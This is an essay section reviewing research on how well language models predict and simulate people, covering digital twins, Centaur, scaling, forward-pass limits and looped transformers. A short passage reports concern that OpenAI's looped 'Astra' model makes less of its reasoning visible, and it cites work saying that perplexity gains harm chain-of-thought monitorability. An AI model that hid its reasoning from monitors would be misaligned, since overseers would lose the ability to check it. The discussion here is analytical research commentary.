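*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The participants then completed the General Social Survey (a long-running American survey of attitudes), a personality test and several economic games, and repeated them two weeks later. The researchers gave a language model what each person had said, except the answers it had to predict, and told it to answer as that person would.

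The first version of the study became well known for predicting people's survey answers 85% as accurately as those people reproduced their own answers on a retest. The researchers have since repeated the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model, and added more baselines. The table shows accuracy on the survey's 150 core questions.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
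| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Claude, given demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Claude, given the interview | 69.4% |
| Claude, given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Decision trees trained on other participants | 72.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B trained on other participants | 75.2% |
| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Knowing someone's age, sex, race and politics improved accuracy by only about one percentage point over always guessing the most common answer. With the interview and the other survey answers, Claude got two thirds of the way from the accuracy of that guess to the retest accuracy. Dividing Claude's accuracy by the retest accuracy would give 92%, which sounds more impressive, but guessing the most common answer would score 75% on the same measure.

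The two trained methods help distinguish errors caused by missing information from those caused by a faulty model. Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller model, received the same information about each person as Claude but had also been trained on other participants' answers to the same questions. It did 2.4 points better, so at least that much of Claude's error was avoidable. The remaining 4.3 points could come from randomness, missing information or mistakes that both models make. Decision trees, a standard statistical method that does not model a mind, did about as well as Claude using only demographic facts and survey answers. Much of the task therefore seems to be learning which opinions go together.

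The interviews did not improve predictions for the economic games, in which people decided, for real money, whether to share with others or trust them. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude's average error was 0.27 with only demographic facts and 0.29 with the interview and survey. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, while the participants' own choices differed by 0.21 between the two sessions.

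Missing information probably explains part of this failure. Even after training on other people's choices, the smaller model had an error of 0.24 with the interviews and surveys and 0.25 without them, and it made the same prediction for nearly everyone. People's accounts of their lives apparently reveal little about what they will do when money is at stake. But Claude's model of people was also faulty, because its predictions leaned more towards the highest-earning choices than the participants' actual choices did.

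### Digital twins and unfamiliar questions

Companies sell simulations of individual people as "digital twins". Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested how well such twins predict people's answers to new questions. Their 1,784 participants had each answered more than 500 questions for an earlier study, which reported that twins matched participants' answers 88% as well as the participants matched their own when retested. The researchers gave all those answers to GPT-4.1 and compared the resulting twins with the participants in 19 new studies, covering 164 outcomes such as willingness to share a news article.

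The researchers measured accuracy by how close a twin's answer was to the person's. On a scale from 1 to 7, answering 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0.83. For each question, they also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and those of the people they represented.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
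| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Twins given hundreds of a person's answers were only 0.002 more accurate than twins given demographic facts, a difference that was not statistically significant. The correlation improved more, which is possible because twins can rank people correctly while getting their answers wrong. If two people rate their lack of control at 2 and 4, and their twins answer 3 and 5, the order is right but each twin is off by a point. Twins that both answered 3 would be just as accurate.

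The twins' answers were also closer to those of GPT-4.1 with no personal information than to those of the people they were meant to represent. Park and colleagues later found the opposite with Claude and the combined interviews and surveys. Their simulations agreed with the real person on 73% of survey questions and with a generic simulation on 64%. Newer models may explain some of the difference, but Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and no version they tested had a correlation above 0.232. The questions probably matter too. Park and colleagues estimate that their interviews stated the answer to about one in ten survey questions and gave some basis for inferring it for another four in ten. A personality test may offer no comparable evidence of how someone would react to a particular news story.

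Other errors are harder to explain by missing information. Peng and colleagues found that twins tended to answer factual questions perfectly when the people they represented did not. They also found that the twins showed a strong default effect, the tendency to keep an option that someone has already selected for you, in a famous experiment but not in a newly designed one. A model that had learned how defaults influence people should have shown the effect in the new experiment too, so the twins may have been repeating the published result.

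Asking a model to play a person may, however, underestimate how well it can predict people. *Bias Cascade* (2026) reports that models could correctly say how people would behave in an experiment and then fail to behave that way when simulating the participants. Giving a model its own forecast beforehand did not significantly help. A language model can therefore have a fairly good model of how people behave and still simulate them poorly.

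### Individuals and averages

A model can have a low average error without distinguishing between individuals at all. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could infer personality from people's writing and found that many models' guesses stayed close to what they would have guessed about anyone. On the personality test in the interview study, Claude's error with only demographic facts was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as predicting the average for everyone. With the interview and survey, its error fell to 0.47, compared with 0.30 for the retest.

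The best guesses about individuals can still misrepresent the group. If 60% of people with a certain background support a policy, guessing "support" for each of them is right most often, but it makes the group look unanimous. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) found that, for one question about immigration, more information about each respondent made the individual predictions more accurate but the overall distribution of answers less accurate.

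Models have a smaller advantage over simple statistics when they predict groups. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), a model trained on surveys misplaced about 4.5% of answers on held-out questions, compared with 5.1% for a statistical model. These figures are the share of predicted answers that would have to move to a different option to match the true distribution. A model could do well on this measure without representing any particular person.

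Training directly on people's answers seems to help predict individuals as well. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes Chiron, an open model with 35 billion parameters trained on questionnaires, personal writing and experiments. Chiron predicted individuals' withheld answers with an average accuracy of 50.4% across 29 areas of behaviour, compared with between 39.3% and 41.8% for GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Chiron's training included most of the questionnaires, though not these respondents. The comparison includes only language models, so it doesn't show how much better Chiron does than always guessing the most common answer. Some of the leading models' error was not due to randomness or missing information, since the researchers removed it with further training and an addition to the network that scores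 psychological traits from the model's internal state.

### Centaur and the shortcut of repetition

Psychology experiments often record a long series of choices, so they can test whether a model can predict a person's choices as they learn. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues turned 160 such experiments into text, covering about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 participants. In a typical experiment, a participant repeatedly chooses between two slot machines and sees how many points each choice wins.

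The researchers trained the language model Llama 3.1 70B further on these records, scoring it only on the participants' choices, and called the result Centaur. They tested it on people whose records were left out of the training. Centaur typically gave the true choice a probability of about 64% (an average loss of 0.44 per choice, using natural logarithms), compared with about 57% (a loss of 0.56) for psychologists' specialised models of the individual experiments. It predicted choices better than those models in all but one experiment. It also still did better when the researchers replaced the spaceships in one experiment's cover story with magic carpets.

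Llama without the extra training had a loss of 0.58, almost as good as the specialised models. This bears more directly on premise 3, because Llama had learned enough from ordinary text to predict a stranger's choices from their earlier ones about as well as theories built for the purpose. The comparison somewhat favours the language models, because the researchers fitted each specialised model with one set of parameters for all participants. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* also notes that the records contain little information about age, personality or background. Centaur could learn what made someone different only from that person's earlier choices.

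A language model can use those earlier choices to predict the next one without modelling the participant's mind. Suppose that one slot machine pays better for the first 50 rounds and the other for the next 50, and that a participant notices the change and switches once. Over 100 rounds, the rule "same again" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices that follow the first. It misses only the switch, which is also the only choice that requires a model of what the participant has learned.

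Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested for this weakness by having models play such games by themselves. When the better machine changed, Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs it never switched. Llama was worse than Centaur at predicting the next choice but adapted better when it played. The two teams disagree about another game, in which people explore more when they have more rounds left. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur explored and scored much as people do, while Namazova and colleagues found that it did not respond to the number of rounds. Playing alone is also a harder test than prediction, because one odd choice becomes part of the record the model must continue.

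In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) took the four experiments that Centaur predicted best and either removed the instructions or replaced them with an order to press J every time. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four experiments in both cases. On two of them, it beat those models even when given only the list of choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical patterns. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* reaches a similar conclusion and adds that Centaur does worse than specialised models on some tasks when the past choices are missing.

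These results weaken the case that Centaur models how people think, but they don't show that it ignores the task. It predicted significantly worse without the original instructions, so it had been using them. Disregarding the instruction to press J was also reasonable, because the record showed a participant pressing other keys and a good predictor should expect that to continue.

### What post-training does to predictions

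Most simulations use post-trained models, so some of their failures may come from post-training rather than from learning from text. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared how well 120 base models and their post-trained versions predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games, such as bargaining over money or deciding whether to believe a seller. It compared the probabilities that the models assigned to the possible decisions, so no model had to play a role.

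The base model's predictions correlated better with the real decisions than the post-trained version's did in 213 of the 235 valid comparisons. The base model still predicted better about five times as often when both versions received identical prompts, whether as plain text or in the chat format that only the post-trained version had been trained on. These counts don't measure how much better the base models did.

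The pattern reversed in one-off games, in choices between lotteries and in the first round of the longer games. Shapira and colleagues propose that post-training pushes a model towards behaviour that people approve of or that theory recommends. This improves its predictions when people act that way, as they often do in simple situations. After several rounds, people start to return favours and take revenge, and a model that predicts sensible behaviour will be wrong. This may also be why Claude's choices in the economic games were too rational.

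*SimBench* (2025), a large benchmark of how well models predict the distribution of answers in a group, found a related trade-off. Post-training models to follow instructions improved their predictions on questions where most people agree and worsened them where opinion is divided. The worse predictions are a real failure of the finished product, but because post-training caused them, they can't show that learning to predict text stops short of modelling people.

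### Whether larger models predict people better

The best model on SimBench scored only 40.8 out of 100, but scores rose steadily with model size. Letting models reason for longer before answering made no difference. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) found no steady improvement with size when models simulated decisions about security and privacy, and the smallest version of GPT-4.1 did better than the full one. Those models had all been through post-training, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size.

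In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using only base models. They evaluated 85 models of the same design, trained on the same collection of web text with different amounts of computation. The models had to predict groups' answers to the World Values Survey, individual choices in Centaur's experiments, and people's answers to a survey from their answers in earlier decades. More computation reduced the loss on all three tasks. The trend explained 97% of the variation in loss on the experiments and at least 85% on the other two tasks.

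The rate of improvement varied widely. The researchers then used 35 larger models to estimate how the lower losses would affect accuracy. In one slot-machine experiment, going from 72% to 90% accuracy would take about 40 times as much computation. On the survey repeated over decades, going from 65% to 70% would take more than 1,000 times as much, and the researchers expect accuracy never to exceed 77%. That limit could exist because a person's earlier answers don't record the illnesses, divorces and new jobs that came afterwards.

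For at least a third of the psychology experiments, there was no good reason to expect scale alone to improve accuracy. To test whether the models only lacked training on these tasks, Ziems and colleagues trained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters directly on the experiments. Larger models then predicted more accurately on one of the five experiments most resistant to scaling, a slot-machine game whose players differed in how strongly they preferred immediate rewards to later ones. Size still made no significant difference on the other four, although larger models did better on two comparison experiments with the same training.

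These four flat results are the best evidence here for the counterargument, but some of them may not reflect a failure to model people. One involves risky choices, and people's attitudes to risk vary between sessions, so even the small models may already be near the entropy floor. Another is a slot-machine game in which the machines' payoffs are related, so that a win on one is a clue about the others. The researchers suspect that people and models infer this relation differently, which would be a real fault in how the models represent human thinking. The largest model in that test had 8 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as Centaur.

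## Whether the obstacle is scale or architecture

Of the models that Ziems and colleagues trained directly, the largest predicted people's choices in four psychology experiments no better than the smallest. Supporters of scale would try again with a model a hundred times larger. Critics doubt that any size would help, because the network's design or its training may rule out the reasoning that such predictions require.

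In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Gwern considered the possibility that abstraction might need an entirely different architecture, in which case "whatever you do, your current models will saturate at poor performance". GPT-3 persuaded Gwern otherwise. Gwern guesses that recurrent networks, the older design that transformers replaced, would also have worked with enough computation and data, and that transformers mainly made learning more efficient.

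A commenter on *The Limit of Language Models* made the critics' point that, however good the training, "some plausible architectures will not be able to do this". The commenter doubted that any setting of GPT-3's parameters could simulate a conscious mind, because each prediction takes so few steps, but allowed that a long written monologue might get around this limit. The author replied that such limits apply to particular designs, not to text prediction in general. This reply defends premise 2 but not premise 3.

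### Where prediction might stall

Suppose a woman writes to a friend about a job she has been offered abroad. She describes the salary, her mother's illness and a quarrel with her brother, thinks for an evening, and then adds "I have decided to". The next word is "go" or "stay". A network that has learned grammar and the tone of personal letters will predict most of the letter well, but to predict this word it may have to reproduce her reasoning. If it can't, and gives each word a probability of 1/2, its loss there will be 1 bit, however large the network is.

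Human writing contains many words that are hard to predict, because people do much of their thinking silently and write down only the result. When they write out their reasoning, as in a mathematical proof, each line makes the next easier to predict. So if the counterargument is right, a network should stall where the writer left the reasoning out.

If a larger network stopped getting better at modelling human minds, it would still get better at everything else, such as facts, spelling habits and the conventions of code. Its average loss would keep falling, which would hide the stall. Such a stall is therefore compatible with the steep drop in OpenAI's loss that Cotra and Denain analysed. It might come from too little computation per word, a training task that rewards the wrong kind of learning, or a lack of lasting memory, and each would need a different remedy.

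### How much one forward pass can compute

A language model runs through its layers in order, once per token. In each pass, it can therefore do only about as many successive steps, each depending on the one before, as it has layers, however many calculations each layer does in parallel.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems that a certain kind of fixed-depth circuit can also solve. Each gate in the circuit switches on if enough of its inputs are on. The proof assumes that the precision of the network's numbers grows only slowly with the length of the text. Most complexity theorists believe that such circuits can't keep track of some simple sequences of changes.

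For example, suppose five dinner guests keep changing seats, two at a time, and a story reports every swap. A child could work out who ends up at the head of the table by moving five name cards around. If the theorists are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers, however wide, can work this out in a single forward pass for stories of every length.

A model can get around this problem by reasoning in writing. If it writes down the new seating after each swap, it only has to apply one swap at a time. Merrill and Sabharwal prove in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024) that how much this helps depends on how much the model may write. If the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model gains little. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can keep track of where the dinner guests sit. If it can grow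 as any fixed power of the length, the model can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, which is the usual definition of a feasible problem.

The limit on a single forward pass is less severe than it sounds, because it concerns stories of unlimited length. Two swaps in a row amount to one rearrangement of the table, so a network can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. A thousand swaps need only ten rounds. If each round took four layers, an 80-layer network could get through 20 rounds, enough for about a million swaps. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal prove that the depth needed for problems like this one grows only with the logarithm of the length. These theorems concern what some setting of the parameters could compute, but training may not find that setting.

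As far as anyone knows, some reasoning can't be shortened like this, because each step depends on the result of the one before. The woman's evening of thought may be reasoning of this kind. In the 1980s the computer scientist Jerome Feldman pointed out that neurons take several milliseconds to respond, so a person who recognises a face in half a second does it in about a hundred steps. A forward pass through a large model has roughly that many layers. At 200 steps per second, three hours of thought would take more than two million steps.

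But predicting a decision can take much less time than making it. The woman's sister might read the letter and know at once that she will stay. A network with too few steps to repeat the woman's deliberation can still predict her decision if there is a quicker way to reach the answer.

### What next-token training rewards

A network might have enough layers and still not learn to use them. Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan showed this in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024) with a puzzle that can be pictured as finding a route from a town square. Five roads lead out of the square, each passing through several villages. The network receives a scrambled list of the road sections and the name of the last village on one of the roads, and has to write the route from the square to that village.

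Only the first village is hard to predict, because finding it means tracing the road back from its end. But next-token training always shows the network the correct text so far. Once the first village is on the page, the network can find each later one by looking up the section of road that starts at the village before it. It soon learns this shortcut, which removes most of the pressure to learn to trace a road. In the experiments, the trained networks kept guessing the first village at random. With five roads, guessing gives a loss of 2.3 bits (log₂ 5) on that word, although its entropy floor is zero because only one answer is possible.

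In this small example, the loss stays above the floor at the one word that requires planning, as the counterargument predicts. But the architecture did not cause the failure. A transformer and Mamba, a recurrent network with a quite different design, both failed, and the networks learned the task when the researchers had them write the route backwards from the destination. Arvid Frydenlund later found other changes to the set-up that let ordinary next-token training succeed. Novels may offer networks a similar shortcut, because an author who has planned the ending writes sentences that each follow easily from the last.

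Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, objects to the training task more broadly. In an interview with Patel in September 2025, he argued that language models learn what people would say, whereas an intelligent system has to learn what will happen when it acts. In his view, predicting text gives a model no goal in the world, and the only mistakes it can discover are about the next word. Supporters of scale often cite Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, in which he argues that general methods that exploit computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Sutton thinks language models may eventually be beaten too, since human text is also human knowledge. His objection may be a good argument against language models as a route to general intelligence, but he concedes that they can predict what people would say, which is much of what premise 3 needs.

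Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, has argued that mistakes accumulate as a model writes. If each token has a probability e of introducing a mistake the model can't recover from, an answer of n tokens avoids such mistakes with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which is 37% for e = 0.001 and n = 1,000. The formula assumes that errors are independent and permanent, but models that reason in writing often correct their mistakes. The formula also applies only to writing text, not to predicting it. When a model predicts the woman's letter, her actual words replace its guesses at every step.

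Another of LeCun's complaints bears more directly on premise 3. He thinks a system should learn to predict an abstract summary of what comes next, because most of the detail is unpredictable or unimportant. Language models do use capacity on details like how a particular website spells "adviser", and in a small enough network this could leave too little for subtler things. A larger network has capacity for both, so his objection is partly about efficiency.

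### Memory and learning after training

Sutton and LeCun also object that language models don't keep learning after training. Their parameters are then fixed, so the only information a model has about a particular person is what the current text contains. The woman's friend, by contrast, has read ten years of her letters and remembers the last time she turned down a job.

Most of this is missing information, in the sense used earlier for predictions about people. Giving a model a lasting memory would therefore lower the entropy floor for this letter, because the model would have more information to predict from. That drop would not show that the old model represented people inaccurately.

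Memory becomes a fault of the design when the text contains information that the model can't use. In a 300-page diary, an apprentice may become a skilled carpenter and start to see houses differently. A human reader learns along with the apprentice, but a network with fixed parameters has to do all of that learning by looking back over the text, and it may be worse at this than at what it learned in training. Gwern suggested in 2020 that wider context windows, which let a model look back over more text, or recurrence might reduce the loss further. A wider window is arguably just more scale, while recurrence is a change of architecture.

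Models can also keep notes. Another participant in the discussion of *The Limit of Language Models* pointed out that, in principle, even a very simple machine can run any program if it has enough space to write things down. They thought this was of little practical use because ordinary training doesn't teach a model to work that way. They expected a better architecture to learn continually from what it observes, so that it wouldn't need the notes.

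### Reasoning before predicting

If a model's loss stays high because it has too few steps, letting it reason in writing before each prediction should lower the loss. But according to overfeed.news, Pachocki of OpenAI wrote in a November 2026 post that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity.

The statement could mean two different things. The standard way to calculate perplexity gives the model one forward pass per token and no chance to write out its reasoning first. If OpenAI measured it this way, the statement is nearly true by definition, and it explains why OpenAI's reasoning models improved so much while the loss stayed the same. If OpenAI did let its models reason first and saw no improvement, the statement is evidence against the idea that a shortage of steps limits prediction, at least on code.

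Reasoning might even make predictions worse, because a model that reasons its way to a single answer may turn a mild preference into a firm conclusion. *BOW* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Mary, who works in a hospital and deals with patients and medical staff all day. The text continues "Mary is a", and the next word is "nurse", although "doctor" would also fit. Suppose that 60% of such texts continue with "nurse" and 40% with "doctor". A predictor that assigns exactly these probabilities has an expected loss of 0.97 bits. One that assigns 95% to "nurse" and 5% to "doctor" after reasoning has an expected loss of 1.77 bits, even though its top guess is right just as often.

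Several groups have therefore trained models to reason in order to predict. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), Qingxiu Dong and colleagues had a model with 14 billion parameters write out its reasoning before predicting a token of mathematical text, and rewarded it when the prediction was right. After this training, the model predicted about 24% of the hardest tokens correctly. Before it, the model got about 20% of them right when it predicted without reasoning, and almost none when it reasoned first.

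Ali Hatamizadeh and colleagues reward a model for the improvement that its reasoning brings, in a method called RLP. If c is the text so far, r the reasoning and x the true next token, the reward is essentially

log₂ p(x | c, r) − log₂ p(x | c)

which is the number of bits by which the reasoning lowered the loss. If thinking about the letter raises the probability of "stay" from 0.5 to 0.8, and the woman does stay, the reward is 0.68 bits. A positive average on new text would mean that written reasoning does reduce prediction loss, provided that the model has learned to reason for that purpose.

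Shen and colleagues designed their method to avoid the overconfidence in the example of Mary. It works as follows.

1. The model reads the text and describes which kinds of word could come next, and why, without settling on one.
2. Another language model, which doesn't change during training, reads only this description and assigns probabilities to the next token.
3. The reward is the probability that it gives to the true token.

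The full version also subtracts a penalty if the description moves these probabilities too far from those the second model would assign after reading the original text. The researchers trained two post-trained models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on about 45,000 words from narrative prose. They chose only words that seemed to require following characters and events across several sentences to predict. This makes the experiment one of the few to train on something like the words the counterargument is about.

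The gains were uneven. On WinoGrande, a test of working out which of two people or things a sentence refers to, the full method raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 64.5% to 71.0% but Llama 3.1-8B's only from 59.6% to 59.8%. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge, Qwen's score fell by a point. Rewarding Qwen only for naming the exact word, much as Dong and colleagues had done, lowered its scores on both tests, including a 12-point drop on MMLU-Pro. Shen and colleagues also report that the descriptions help predict the next word, but they tested this with multiple-choice questions, so it is unclear how much the training would lower the loss on a novel.

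Finished models also seem able to do more reasoning without a chain of thought when their base models have lower loss, according to evidence collected in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026). So developers had not yet reached whatever limit a single forward pass has.

### Looped transformers

A looped transformer runs the text through the same layers several times before it predicts a token. 新智元's *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026) compares an ordinary transformer to a tower that the data climbs once, and a looped one to a spiral staircase that reuses the same few steps on every turn. Looping makes the network deeper without adding parameters. If a single pass could combine the thousand seat changes at the dinner in pairs, ten passes could be enough to combine them all.

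Nikunj Saunshi and colleagues at Google compared the two designs in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025). On many reasoning tasks, k layers looped L times performed nearly as well as an ordinary network with k × L layers, which had about L times as many parameters in its layers. The looped networks were worse on average at predicting text and at recalling facts, presumably because they had less room to store them. This fits the idea that average loss can be a poor guide to reasoning ability, and an experimenter who looked only at average loss would conclude that looping does harm.

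In 2025, Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained a larger looped model, with 3.5 billion parameters. They claimed that its scores on reasoning tests kept improving until it used as much computation as a 50-billion-parameter model. 新智元 makes the stronger claim that, with enough turns, the model performed like one with 50 billion parameters.

At least one leading model may now use the technique. In early September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new method had improved OpenAI's forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, and would make less of its thinking visible. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, identifies the method as looping part of the network, or "recurrent depth". OpenAI has not described the design, but Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers responded that the company had limited looping to keep the model's reasoning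 legible, which comes close to confirming that the model uses it. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, still treats the architecture as a rumour.

According to 机器之心's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, Pachocki said that the depth of computation in current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If the report is right, the change is probably modest. Doubling the depth would help a great deal with the dinner guests, because each extra round doubles the number of swaps that the network can combine. For reasoning that can't be shortened, it would only double the number of steps, and a forward pass would still have far fewer steps than an evening's thought.

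Astra's written reasoning is shorter than that of earlier models, possibly because loops now do some of the reasoning. Raschka's simpler explanation, as summarised by 机器之心, is that stronger models make fewer mistakes and so need to write out less reasoning. In the previous generation, GPT-5.6 Luna used 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar performance, and nobody attributed that difference to looping.

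Looping in Astra also can't explain why OpenAI's loss began to fall faster in 2026. Mowshowitz dates the renewed improvement in pretraining to GPT-5.3, several models before Astra. Those earlier models may have had undisclosed design changes of their own.

### Limits that models have already passed

Supporters of scale have a strong reply, which is that language models have passed many of the limits people predicted for them. In a recent example from Raschka, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a test that mixes logic puzzles with generalisation to new situations, and its successor Astra scored 99.9%.

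One forecast is unusually useful here because it starts from prediction loss. Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, imagined a judge who reads a scientific paper token by token and tries to tell whether a person or a machine wrote it. The judge decides when the odds reach 10 to 1. The number of tokens that the machine survives is roughly

T ≈ s × ln 10 / (L − L∞)

where L is the machine's loss and L∞ the entropy floor, both per token in natural logarithms, and s is how many times slower a human judge is than a perfect one. From an online game in which people guessed whether they were chatting with a machine, Liu estimated s at between 5 and 14. The scaling law of the time put GPT-4's distance from the floor at about 0.14, so with s = 10 it would survive about 160 tokens. Under the same law, doubling that number takes about 90 times as much computation. Liu concluded that a scaled-up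 GPT that could write human-like papers would cost about 200 years of the world's GDP, and that the first AI to match human scientists would almost certainly be something else.

Less than three years later, language models are producing new mathematics. Liu was right that scale alone would not achieve this first, since the models that did also had extensive post-training and reasoned in writing. But the forecast used the wrong test. A proof can be correct without reading as if a person wrote it, so a model didn't need to come near the entropy floor to produce one.

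The same distinction weakens the reply. The counterargument is about loss, and post-training and written reasoning greatly increased what models can do while the loss barely changed. A model can learn to prove theorems by practising on them, but this avoids the obstacle to prediction without removing it.

The record of OpenAI's loss is better evidence for the reply, because the loss fell steeply in 2026 after years in which prediction seemed to have stopped improving. Raschka says pretraining never stopped improving and was just too dull to attract attention. The plateau was therefore not a permanent limit, at least for code. But if Astra is looped, part of the later progress came with a change of architecture, so supporters of scale can't credit all of it to scale.

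### What would tell the two views apart

A change of architecture can lower the loss in two ways, and only one of them supports the counterargument. Researchers usually describe how loss falls with computation C by a formula such as

loss = E + A / Cᵇ

where E, A and b are constants fitted to a family of models. A more efficient design has a smaller A, so it reaches a given loss with less computation, but the older design would get there eventually. If the older design faces a real barrier, its E is higher, and no amount of computation will make up the difference.

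A scaling law fitted to one family of models can't reveal an architectural barrier that they all share. The law in Liu's essay has a constant term, E, of 1.69 nats per token, or about 0.54 bits per character, which Liu reads as the entropy of human text. But if every model in the family had the same permanent fault, E would also include the loss from that fault. Independent estimates of the entropy of English are too imprecise to show whether it does. Liu cites one, based on compression, of 0.7 ± 0.2 bits per character.

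The comparison also has to use the right words. In *Paloma*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) measured models' loss separately on 546 kinds of English text and code, because a single average hides the differences. A test of the counterargument would measure loss more narrowly, on words that depend on what someone in the text believes or has decided, such as "garage" in the story about the wine or "stay" in the letter. It would compare this with the loss on words that are just as rare and depend on equally distant clues, but not on anyone's state of mind.

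Experimenters would then train ordinary transformers of many sizes on the same text and measure the loss on each set of words. Suppose the loss on the words about minds falls from 0.90 to 0.84 and then to 0.82 bits with each tenfold increase in computation. Each improvement is a third of the one before, so the loss should level off at about 0.81. To find out whether 0.81 is the entropy floor or a limit of the architecture, they would train looped networks with the same amount of computation. Twelve layers run twice, for example, take about as much computation as 24 ordinary layers. The experimenters could also train some networks to reason before predicting, counting the reasoning as part of the computation, and give others more of the writer's earlier text.

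| Result on words that depend on someone's thinking | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Loss keeps falling with size in ordinary transformers | Scale is enough, at least so far |
| Ordinary transformers level off but looped ones go lower | Too few steps in a forward pass |
| Both level off, but networks trained to reason first go lower | Too few steps, or a training task that doesn't teach the reasoning |
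| Loss falls only when the model sees more of the writer's earlier text | Missing information |
| Nothing lowers the loss | The entropy floor, or a fault that all the designs share |

Researchers have done parts of this. Ziems and colleagues varied model size but used only one architecture. Saunshi and colleagues compared architectures at equal computation, but didn't test them on words whose prediction depends on modelling minds. Outsiders can't study the largest models this way, and the published curves are hard to interpret because they show loss by date. Raschka has asked to see OpenAI's chart plotted against training computation, which would at least show how much of the recent fall in loss came from scale.

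## Whether predicting a thought amounts to thinking it

Suppose someone runs these experiments and one of the networks predicts "go" or "stay" as well as anyone could from the woman's letter. According to Premise 4, a system that models a thought well enough to predict its expression can think that thought. The example of the woman's sister gives us a reason to doubt this. The sister could tell at once that the woman would stay, but she may have relied only on the fact that the woman had stayed every time before, and done none of the thinking that led to the decision.

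### Four ways of relating to a thought

A landlady might refuse to sign anything while her astrological almanac lists Mercury as retrograde. Her lodger doesn't know what "retrograde" means, but he has looked at the almanac. When he asks her to sign a new lease, he correctly predicts that she will say "after the twentieth". He has registered that she thinks Mercury is retrograde, since he can report it and predict what she will do, but he doesn't have the thought itself in mind.

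A neighbour then explains that a planet is retrograde when it appears to move from east to west against the stars, the reverse of its usual direction. The lodger now has the thought in mind. If he works out that Mercury will be a little further west among the stars tomorrow than today, he is reasoning from that thought. He could do all this without believing the thought, if he suspected that the almanac had the dates wrong.

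Premise 4 requires having the thought in mind and being able to reason from it. It does not require believing the thought, so a model could have the thought that the earth is flat without being mistaken about the earth. The lodger only had to register the thought to make his first forecast. The signal for out-of-date beliefs that Sahin and colleagues found inside a language model may also only register that David is wrong about the wine.

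The lodger can predict the landlady because she follows a simple rule. People's conclusions about physics, or about who committed a murder, don't follow one, and philosophers have long disagreed about how anyone predicts them.

### Theory or simulation

Two accounts of how people predict each other have competed since the 1980s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997). The theory-theory holds that people rely on a largely unconscious theory of how minds work. One of its principles might be that people normally do what they believe will get them what they want. Simulation theory holds that people use their own minds as a model. A chess player, for example, predicts an opponent's next move by imagining having the opponent's position and aims, then deciding what to do. Similarly, an engineer can predict how an aircraft will behave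 by calculation or by testing a model of it in a wind tunnel.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that simulation depends on theory. If he imagines being a suspension bridge in a high wind, what he imagines depends on what he knows about physics, so imagining someone else's beliefs should depend on what he knows about minds. Defenders of simulation replied that people are similar to each other in a way they aren't to bridges, so a person can simply let their own thinking run and see what it produces. Most researchers now expect the right account to combine simulation and theory.

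A language model has no human mind to run when its training begins, and everything it uses to predict people comes from their text. Training might give it only a theory of people, or it could build machinery that reasons about a subject much as people do. Some simulation theorists define simulation as reuse, meaning that a predictor simulates other people's thoughts about a subject when it predicts them with the same mechanism it uses to think about that subject itself. Researchers could test for reuse in a network by checking whether the parts that solve a textbook physics problem also work out what a physicist in a novel will say.

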